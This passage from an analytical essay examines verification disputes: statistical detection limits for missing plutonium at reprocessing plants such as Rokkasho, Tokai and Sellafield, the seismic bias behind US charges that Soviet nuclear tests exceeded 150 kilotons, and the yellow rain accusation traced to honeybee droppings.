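A loss of about 15 significant quantities can stay below the threshold, and a loss of one is barely more likely to raise an alarm than no loss. Moving the threshold cannot solve this. To catch a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the inspector would have to raise an alarm at every balance that did not show a gain of at least 115 kg, and 94% of compliant years would produce a false alarm. Miller's figures are still an estimate for a plant at full capacity. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, Japan recovered no additional plutonium from spent fuel in 2025.

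Inspectors can detect smaller losses when plants are smaller or measurements are better. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5%. For plutonium, σ is then 4 kg, the alarm threshold is 6.6 kg, and the inspector has a 64% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. At Rokkasho, the same halving of the error would reduce Miller's 246 kg to 123 kg.

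In practice, thresholds are often higher than the 5% false alarm goal implies. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, puts the usual threshold between 2σ and 3σ, which corresponds to false alarm probabilities between 2.3% and 0.13%. At 3σ, the threshold at Rokkasho would be 224 kg.

Inspectors need a wider margin partly because they have to estimate σ from past data. Burr and colleagues consider an alarm on the difference between an operator's measurement and an inspector's, with σ estimated from ten paired measurements at each of three earlier inspections. If noise and calibration errors are equally large, a multiplier of 1.65 has only a 38% chance of keeping the true false alarm probability at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of that, the inspector needs a multiplier of 2.94. The bell curve is also an assumption. *Evaluating Safeguards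 Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) compares it with other curves, some of them fitted to detector readings taken as experimenters removed plates from fuel elements. The early results suggest that checks for partly emptied items work in a more complicated way than the standard formulas assume.

The choice of α may matter less than the quality of the instruments. In *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, Mullen and Reardon (1981) varied seven inputs in a model of inspections at plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. The inspector's measurement capability, the quantity to be detected and the plant's throughput most affected the probability of detection. Throughput, the quantity to be detected and the desired detection probability most affected cost. The false alarm probability was not among the three most influential inputs for either outcome.

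### Frequent balances and slow losses

Closing the balance more often reduces σ, because less plutonium passes through the plant between stocktakings. It also means more tests. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of compliant years. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the inspector must raise the monthly threshold from 1.645σ to 2.63σ.

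Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how a state would divert the material. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which it disappears in small amounts. Suppose the yearly σ of 75 kg at Rokkasho came from twelve independent monthly errors of about 22 kg each, and both schemes had a yearly false alarm probability of 5%.

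| Loss | Detected by one yearly test | Detected by twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 92 kg in a single month | 34% | 95% |
| 246 kg spread evenly over the year | 95% | 43% |

Monthly tests are much better than a yearly test at catching a sudden loss, but much worse at catching a slow one because no single month's loss stands out. Bonner and colleagues recall that some specialists in the 1980s expected monthly balances to improve detection generally, until an analysis showed that a yearly test is better against a well-planned slow diversion.

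Inspectors can look for slow losses by adding up successive balances, which gives the cumulative MUF. The closing stock of one month is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it enters the two balances with opposite signs and cancels out of the total. In Avenhaus and Zamir's game-theory model, the operator spreads a diversion over several periods to escape detection, and the inspector chooses the best test for a given false alarm probability. If the timing of the alarm does not matter, the inspector's best choice is to test the cumulative MUF. If early detection matters and the operator can stop after a suspiciously high reading, the equations become too complex for an exact solution, so they worked out examples numerically.

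Another method, Page's test, keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

P(j) = max(0, P(j − 1) + MUF(j)/σ(j) − k)

The test keeps a running total, adding each period's material unaccounted for (MUF), measured in standard deviations, minus an allowance k. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A large k with a low threshold is suited to detecting sudden losses, and a small k with a high threshold to detecting slow ones. Bonner and colleagues consider it reasonable to run both versions, with thresholds set by simulation to keep the false alarm probability for the whole year at 5%. A state could still take half a significant quantity in one year and half in the next. Burr and colleagues note that this lowers the chance of detection if inspectors judge each year separately, although the diversion takes longer.

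Miller was more hopeful about frequent balances because he assumed that the error would stay at 1% of whatever passed through between stocktakings. On that basis, weekly balances could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg even at a large plant. Lyman objects that a full stocktaking, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week. Operators can instead use near-real-time accountancy, which means estimating how much material is inside the equipment while it runs, but those measurements are much less certain.

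### When plants came up short

The formulas assume that errors are random and average zero. But at some plants the shortfall kept growing for years because plutonium was collecting where nobody could measure it well.

One of these plants, at Tokai in Japan, made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed that powder was sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, or nearly nine significant quantities. The operating company could measure the powder without removing it from the boxes, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%. According to Lyman, even if all 69 kg was in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The IAEA wanted the company to cut the boxes open, but the company resisted.

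The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in May 1994. It asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. Japanese officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified it in April. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report from an anti-nuclear news service, adds that the company had expected about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 boxes, but three held a total of 43 kg. The company then shut the plant and spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment. In November 1996, about eight years after the first signs of trouble, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

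WISE also quotes the physicist Jinzaburo Takagi, who asked why Japan could "get away with this" when North Korea came under attack over smaller suspected amounts. A government that already considered a Japanese weapons programme very unlikely could defend treating the two countries differently.

In January 2003 the science ministry announced a larger gap at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, as The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported. This was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. It compared the plutonium calculated to be in the spent fuel with the amount the plant measured. The ministry denied that anyone had removed plutonium. At first it presumed that 94 kg had gone into waste water unmeasured and that 29 kg had decayed into another element, according to the Pakistani newspaper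 Dawn.

By April the ministry had put the plutonium in liquid waste at 106 kg and attributed another 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg unexplained, more than seven significant quantities. The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed these findings, according to the Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman questions how the ministry arrived at such exact figures, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure. According to *Data*, from the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, Japan first published plant-by-plant changes in its plutonium stocks with its figures for 2004.

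European plants had similar trouble. In 2002 Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, reported an "unacceptable" MUF at a plutonium plant in Cadarache, France. About two years later, it accepted the explanation that the inspectors' measurements differed from the operator's and that records of old material were poor.

At Sellafield in Britain, an audit published in February 2005 showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, BNFL, said this did not mean any material had left its plants, and praised the measurement system at Thorp, the site's reprocessing plant. Three months later the public learned that a pipe at Thorp had been leaking for months, spilling about 190 kg of plutonium in solution. BNFL's safeguards staff had noticed an anomaly in March, eight months after the leak began, and took another month to confirm the cause. The anomaly reflected a real loss, although nobody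 had diverted anything. It was noticed far too late to meet the one-month goal, and about 24 significant quantities had leaked.

According to Lyman, neither the IAEA nor Euratom accused a state of a violation over any of these discrepancies. He criticizes the IAEA for this reluctance, which he thinks let disputes drag on for years. But an inspectorate has reason to hesitate, since an accusation over the powder at the Tokai fuel plant or the leak at Thorp would have been mistaken. The remaining 59 kg at the reprocessing plant is harder to judge, because an unexplained difference of that size neither shows a diversion nor rules one out.

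### The dispute over large plants

Miller concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The agency had acknowledged the difficulty by adopting a second, looser goal based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. Its revised criteria of 1991 omitted that goal. Lyman suggests that dropping it may have served to hide how little accounting could achieve.

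He also argues that the 5% limit on false alarms is out of date. After the attacks of September 2001, people accepted more false alarms at airports in return for better security, and he thinks nuclear inspectors should do the same. This would help little at Rokkasho. With a false alarm probability of 20%, the loss that inspectors could catch 95% of the time would fall only from 246 kg to 186 kg, which is still 23 significant quantities. A false alarm can also cost much more at a plutonium plant than at an airport, judging by the cleaning bill at Tokai.

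Cochran also criticizes the other goals. He estimates that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, and that a state with a pilot plant could do so in a year. A state that had prepared in advance could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late. He also considers the significant quantities about eight times too large. Reducing the quantity for plutonium by that factor would mean looking for a loss of about 1 kg.

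The IAEA responds that accounting is one of several measures. Its inspectors also use seals and cameras, check that plants match their declared designs, and in many states may visit other sites. After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme in 1991, the agency also began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole. A state that wanted to hide 8 kg of plutonium in the measurement error at Rokkasho would still have to get it out of the building unseen. This is a substantial reply, but it is hard to test because no one can easily quantify how likely cameras and similar measures are to detect a diversion. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, concede this difficulty.

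Lyman inferred that accounting had made little progress since 1990 because the IAEA's figure of 1% for measurement error at reprocessing plants had not changed. The IAEA still gave that figure in 2022, but it is a benchmark based on operating experience from the 1970s, so it does not show what the best plants can do today. His stronger objection is that inspectors could not count on full cooperation in a state that had decided to divert plutonium. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho named such cooperation, between the IAEA, the state and the operator, as the most important factor in the system's success.

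## The charge that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded 150 kilotons

The US government was more willing to make accusations over Soviet nuclear tests than the inspectorates had been over missing plutonium. Between 1981 and 1990 it repeatedly charged the Soviet Union with a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton treaty limit. The charge rested mainly on seismic readings that were too high, for a reason government scientists had identified years earlier.

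### A treaty in force but not ratified

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Verification needs did not determine this limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, recount that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three limits.

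Nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have made verification easier by showing how seismic signals related to yield at each site. The exchange depended on ratification, but President Carter set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban on testing, and the Reagan administration then refused to ratify it, saying it could not be verified. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

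### Hot rock and cold rock

A seismic magnitude is the logarithm of the size of a wave, adjusted for distance, so one unit means a wave ten times as large. American analysts relied on P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the deep Earth and arrive first. To convert magnitude into yield they needed explosions of known size, and they used American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The government kept its formula secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large explosions in Nevada:

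log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, stiff rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion registers larger there. The French tests could not reveal the problem because the rock under the Sahara site is hot too. It became apparent with Longshot, an 80-kiloton American test on an Alaskan island in 1965, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

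The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) put the difference between Nevada and the Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. In the formula above, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 units, so an error of 0.35, the midpoint of that range, multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or 2.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 410 kilotons. If a tenfold increase added only 0.75 units, the multiplier would be 2.9.

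Researchers could check this without access to the Soviet Union, because an explosion also produces surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that applying the Nevada formula to P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. The travel times of P waves near Semipalatinsk gave a separate estimate of the bias there, 0.45 units.

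Even without this bias, noise would have made half of all tests with a yield of exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit. The table shows how bias changes that fraction if the estimates have the same factor-of-2 scatter as in the earlier 10-kiloton example.

| Bias left uncorrected (magnitude units) | Middle estimate for a 150-kiloton test | Chance of an estimate above 150 | Chance of an estimate above 225 |
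|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons | 50% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 231 kilotons | 89% | 53% |
| 0.35 | 411 kilotons | 99.8% | 96% |

If the estimates are still biased by even 0.15 units, an alarm threshold of 225 kilotons no longer protects a state that tests at the 150-kiloton limit from a false accusation.

### Half a correction

Scientists in the Defense Department demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept their conclusion. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims.

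Two of the centre's leading seismologists, Thomas Eisenhauer and Robert Zavadil, had meanwhile found from surface waves that the official formula overstated Soviet yields. Their own organization and other defence officials strongly opposed them, according to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997). Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, sat on the panel that reviewed their work in the late 1970s. He recalls that after a majority agreed that the official estimates were too high, nobody asked the panel to meet again.

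The centre adopted a correction in 1977. Evernden and Marsh give it as 0.2 units and say that the evidence already supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. They found no stated reason for the lower figure. Van der Vink and Paine say the centre's scientific reviewers chose it out of caution, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

Such caution was built into the measurement, when it belonged in the choice of an alarm threshold. An official who later read that a Soviet test had measured 230 kilotons could not tell that the figure included a safety margin, and might well add another when interpreting it.

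The Office of Technology Assessment reports that scientific panels repeatedly recommended larger corrections over the following decade, and that the government raised its correction several times. Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the correction was still much too low that year.

### The case for the charge

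The accusers had two main seismic arguments. First, several explosions in Kazakhstan had produced much larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons. Second, the largest magnitudes there had risen from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to about 6.2 some two years later, so if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit at first, it must have gone well beyond it afterwards.

They also distrusted the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow. Under the correction, tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons counted as legal. The institute believed that the high readings clustered at one part of the Kazakh site pointed to real violations, even though the estimates were uncertain.

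Reagan officials treated that uncertainty as a danger in itself. Robert Barker, who led the American side in talks on test limits, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. He argued that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons or less, so illegal tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful. The ability to conduct such tests occasionally, he said, "cannot be denied the Soviets under the present treaty provisions". He also complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory and were extrapolating from tests elsewhere.

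William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, went further in June 1988. He told Congress that the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and that the United States could not yet do so. That was why the administration said "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". This position reflected the administration's demand for strict compliance with every provision of every agreement. O'Neill records that President Reagan told Congress in 1985 that his administration would "not accept anything less".

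Burns's reasoning fails because a measurement too poor to establish compliance is not evidence of a violation. A government that reasoned this way could accuse any state it could not monitor.

Barker's point about uncertainty is better. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that three such tests would have about one chance in 64,000. But a cheater would not need a reading that low. The office itself said that an estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely. With the same scatter, the estimate for a single 300-kiloton test would fall below 190 about one time in ten. Occasional cheating was therefore possible, as Barker said, but this did not show that any had happened, and a series of such tests would almost certainly have shown up.

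The rise in magnitudes is harder to judge without numbers. The table applies Evernden and Marsh's formula to both periods.

| Correction for bias | Estimated yield at magnitude 5.8 | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 150 kilotons | 473 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official from 1977) | 112 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 73 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
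| 0.45 | 55 kilotons | 173 kilotons |

The early tests could have been at the limit only if the bias was as low as 0.1, half the official figure and less than a third of the lowest value Evernden and Marsh considered defensible. If the bias was larger, the early tests were well below 150 kilotons, and the rise could simply mean that the Soviet Union had begun to use more of what the treaty allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible reason for the rise, a decision to move larger tests from the Arctic island site of Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

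### A tied vote

The US government was divided. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987 the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office believed that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. The dispute depended on the size of the bias, which seismologists could measure.

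The weapons laboratory at Livermore had already examined the statistics of Soviet tests for signs of cheating. Its head of treaty verification, Milo Nordyke, told the Senate in February 1987 that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a yield limit, and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. His testimony carries some weight because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons for the United States and had no obvious reason to excuse Soviet violations.

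The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in a 1988 study. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the limit, but all of these estimates were within the scatter expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. The office applied the same method to American tests and found roughly as many apparent violations. Treating the Soviet estimates as proof of violations would therefore have meant accusing the United States as well.

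For the six largest Kazakh explosions between 1976 and 1986, Sykes and his colleagues found an average of about 150 kilotons, using their own calibration and a bias of 0.35. They had chosen that value to make P waves agree with surface waves, so the agreement was not independent evidence. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction, 0.45, yet still put the mean of several large tests at about 175 kilotons. They expected some detail of the seismology to explain the excess and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 instead of 150. The gap is small in seismic terms. Another 0.05 units of bias would bring 175 down to about 152, but remote readings alone could not establish that the bias was that large.

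Administration witnesses told Congress that the office's study was "flawed". When the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked for technical evidence, the witnesses produced none, and the chairman criticized them in a foreword to the published hearing.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Both favoured such a ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Hafemeister also thinks politics shaped the 1987 finding, because Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing the United States to stop testing. Frank Gaffney, from the other side of the debate, lends some support to this view. He had just left a senior post at the Defense Department when he wrote in 1988 that some officials valued the administration's preferred monitoring method because it could not verify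 a complete ban. That explains why some people welcomed the charge, though others may have sincerely believed it.

### Measuring at each other's test sites

Gaffney meant CORRTEX, a method that requires a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismologists could match this once they had calibrated their formula on a few Soviet explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could supply those yields, and foreign inspectors would then not be needed at every test.

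In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held a joint experiment in which each exploded a nuclear device near the 150-kiloton limit at its own test site and let the other measure it from close by. The Soviet Union's agreement to take part was some evidence that it had not been cheating. A calibrated formula for estimating yield could be applied to old seismic records as well as new ones, so if the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit at that site, the experiment would have helped the United States prove it.

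In the American half of the experiment, CORRTEX put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports, which was an apparent American violation. The State Department said that the explosion conformed to the treaty, and the American ambassador to the talks said that its yield was clearly below the limit. American officials were allowing their own test a margin for error that they had been reluctant to allow Soviet tests. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismologists, using the distant readings that Washington had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons. Measurement error could explain the CORRTEX result. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 would give 155 or more over one time in five.

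The United States did not publish the yield of the Soviet test, although Moscow was reportedly willing to release it. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions, which gave outsiders another check. A seismic station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those recordings all matched the announced ones to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, and the Soviet Union itself supplied the yields, but the results fit what critics of the charge had been saying.

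In February 1990, the Bush administration's first compliance report replaced the finding of "likely violation" with a statement that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister treats this as a withdrawal and attributes it to the on-site measurements and a proper allowance for geology. But the report did not say that the accusation had been wrong, so it was unclear whether the evidence was flawed or the tests had exceeded the limit.

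That September, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty with new rules for on-site measurement. It was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion.

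## Yellow rain and the charge of Soviet toxin warfare

In a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. This was a much more serious accusation than the one about nuclear yields, which was still in dispute. Haig also announced physical evidence from Southeast Asia, "abnormally high levels of three potent mycotoxins", which are poisons that moulds produce. Using them in war would violate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and making or supplying them as weapons would violate the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972.

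Most of the reports from Laos came from the Hmong, a highland people many of whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. The communists kept attacking them after winning the war in 1975. Refugees described aircraft releasing a liquid, usually yellow, that sounded like rain on the roofs. They said that people caught in it vomited, bled and blistered, and that some people died, as did animals and crops. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the totals reported up to December 1981 as 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia. Haig's report to Congress in March 1982 added more than 3,000 deaths in Afghanistan, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War*. Haig's report accused Moscow of a "genocidal campaign", as Beecher (1982) reported in the Boston Globe.

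### From one leaf sample to a speech in Berlin

The refugees' accounts were a good reason to investigate. The Carter administration protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and published the evidence it had after all three denied the charge. But the US Army found no known chemical weapon in the samples that refugees handed over.

In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military medical intelligence, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, mycotoxins that had killed thousands of Soviet peasants who ate mouldy bread in 1944. Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota tested a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia and reported three trichothecenes. Watson passed the result to the other intelligence agencies on 17 August, and Haig gave his speech 27 days later.

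In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified memoranda to reconstruct those weeks. All three were critics of the charge, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the best known. They found that no second laboratory had checked the result. A Thai officer had supplied the sample, and the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian force whose soldiers had fallen ill, could not explain how anyone had spread a poison. An American doctor who examined the patients blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. Watson and her colleagues thought it unwise to publish without more tests. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, urged Haig to keep the result from the press until the government could secure "the maximum impact".

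The Minnesota result was an alarm that became a public accusation before anyone had tried to repeat the analysis. The army's laboratory had no test it considered reliable until October 1982.

### Witnesses, defectors and intercepts

Nearly all the Hmong accounts came from two refugee camps in Thailand run by former officers of the CIA-backed army. Hmong leaders there chose whom the Americans would meet and left out people who did not claim to have seen an attack. A US Army medical team that visited in October 1979 used a questionnaire that began by asking about the refugee's health "prior to this incident". Many refugees also hoped cooperating would help them get asylum. Such interviews would produce accounts of attacks whether or not any had happened, so the accounts' likelihood ratio is close to 1.

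Haig's report claimed that the victims shared a set of symptoms. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, went through 217 interviews and found bloody vomiting in 8%, bloody diarrhoea in 10%, and rashes or blisters in 21%. Only five people, about 2%, described the full set.

In November 1983 the State and Defense Departments sent a joint team to Thailand to check earlier accounts of attacks. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) describes the team's findings, using telegrams that the government later declassified. A man who had claimed to see an attack and six deaths "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and had never experienced one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found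 no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Two years into its work, it told Washington that the information about the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions, but the government did not publish this judgement.

Watson's agency replied that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983. That would explain why the team found no new victims, but not why earlier witnesses changed their accounts.

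Defectors and prisoners provided little evidence for the charge. A Lao pilot said he had fired rockets that gave off coloured smoke, which he "surmised" was poison. A US Air Force pilot who questioned him again thought the rockets had probably contained small metal darts. A retired CIA officer wrote that he and his colleagues had debriefed hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers in 1981–83, and that none of them knew of such weapons. Refugees brought out many samples of the yellow material, but nobody recovered a contaminated rocket, shell or bomb. Hundreds of attacks should have left thousands of fragments, so this absence is evidence against the charge. It is weaker evidence for the remote mountains of Laos than for the Cambodian border, where outsiders could reach the fighters more easily.

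Officials relied heavily on secret intelligence, which they said showed military activity at the time and place of every reported attack that caused deaths. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents in 2007 and found matching military activity for more than 60% of the reports from 1979 to 1982. The significance of that figure depends on how often there was military activity on other days. One Hmong woman told the joint team that aircraft flew over her village every two or three days. If that was typical, a date picked at random would match a flight 33% to 50% of the time, and 60% would be only 1.2 to 1.8 times the rate expected by chance. The reported dates were also doubtful, since three families from one village could not agree to within four months on when an attack had happened.

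### What the laboratories found

The Minnesota laboratory and one at Rutgers University eventually reported trichothecenes in six environmental samples and in the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people. Government laboratories could not confirm these results. According to Meselson and Robinson, the US Army tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine. Swedish scientists found none in about 50 samples, and French tests were also negative.

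Several laboratories tested the same yellow sample from Laos, C-168-81. The Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, about twice the highest natural level on record, which Schiefer gives as 71.5 in *The Possible Use of Chemical Warfare Agents in Southeast Asia*. The army and Porton Down each tested a portion with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any T-2.

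Defenders of the charge argued that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories were ready to test for them. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But sample C-168-81 reached Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack. For the defenders' argument to hold, the toxin would have had to survive those months, including the journey out of Laos, and then decay in storage. Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing that it would.

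The positive blood tests have a similar problem. Army researchers who injected monkeys with T-2 found that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Most refugees from Laos gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks, so a positive result would have been surprising even if they had been attacked. Contamination could explain the positive results, because the Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with much larger amounts of the same toxins.

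The best check on the blood tests is to compare alleged victims with people who reported no attack. Meselson and Robinson recount that an official in military medical intelligence tabulated the Minnesota results in April 1987.

| Group | People tested | People with a positive result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victims | 142 | 40 | 28% |
| Controls | 146 | 24 | 16% |

A positive result was therefore about 1.7 times as common among alleged victims as among controls. A likelihood ratio of 1.7 raises a probability from 10% to 16%. The ratio for real exposure would be higher if many of the alleged victims had not been exposed. But the 40 positive results are not independent evidence, because they all came from one laboratory. The official also noticed that no divided sample tested positive in more than one portion. He concluded that the results could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare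 but did not disprove it. His figures contradict Katz and Singer's statement that all the controls were negative.

Haig had said that the toxins were not native to the region, which was wrong, at least for small amounts. Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported an attack, and in 1987 British scientists found them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the controls in the Canadian study lived in Bangkok and ate refrigerated food, unlike the villagers. She also pointed out that only one of 13 Thai samples of the suspected mould had produced trichothecenes in the laboratory. Her objections make it harder to attribute a reading as high as 143 parts per million to natural mould, but a laboratory error could still explain it.

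The most troubling result for the critics came from an autopsy on a Cambodian fighter. Mirocha and the Rutgers chemist Joseph Rosen each found high levels of trichothecenes in the tissue. The toxins were most concentrated in the stomach and gut, which suggests he ate mouldy food. But he could also have inhaled droplets, coughed them up and swallowed them, so the toxins' location doesn't show how he was poisoned.

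### Pollen and honeybees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a yellow sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Investigators in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, and all were mainly pollen. American officials suggested that Soviet weapon makers had added the pollen so that the toxins would lodge in the lungs, and Watson called the material "a very clever, clever mixture".

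Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mix, even on a single leaf. The grains were hollow, as if something had digested their contents. When a colleague of Meselson's described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale expert on honeybees, Seeley said they sounded like bee droppings.

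In March 1984, entomologists did not know whether the region's wild bees defecated together, so Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul went to find out. In *The Search for Yellow Rain*, a 1986 interview in Arms Control Today, Meselson describes standing under a yellow shower that lasted about five minutes and left some 200 spots on each square metre. The bees were too high to see or hear. The joint State and Defense team experienced another shower a few weeks later.

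Biologists later found a reason for these flights. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes a 1989 study in which bees weighed 20% less after flying out and returning to the nest. Losing weight reduces the heat they generate, which protects their larvae on hot days. Refugees had typically reported attacks on sunny afternoons with little wind. These reports fit the bee explanation, but pilots spraying poison would also have chosen such weather.

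The pollen is much better evidence. Droppings from local bees should contain hollow pollen grains from local plants, in a mixture that varies from spot to spot. It is very hard to see why a weapon made in the Soviet Union would contain such pollen. This finding distinguishes between the two explanations more clearly than any other in the affair, and it shows that the yellow spots were not a weapon. It also damages the testimony, because witnesses had identified these spots as the poison. If a different substance in the same showers had killed people, the witnesses failed to notice or collect it.

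People can mistake bee droppings for poison even in peacetime. In 1976, villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu called similar showers "yellow rain", and some thought aircraft had sprayed them. Chinese scientists found no unusual illness, and the drops contained pollen.

### What bees cannot explain

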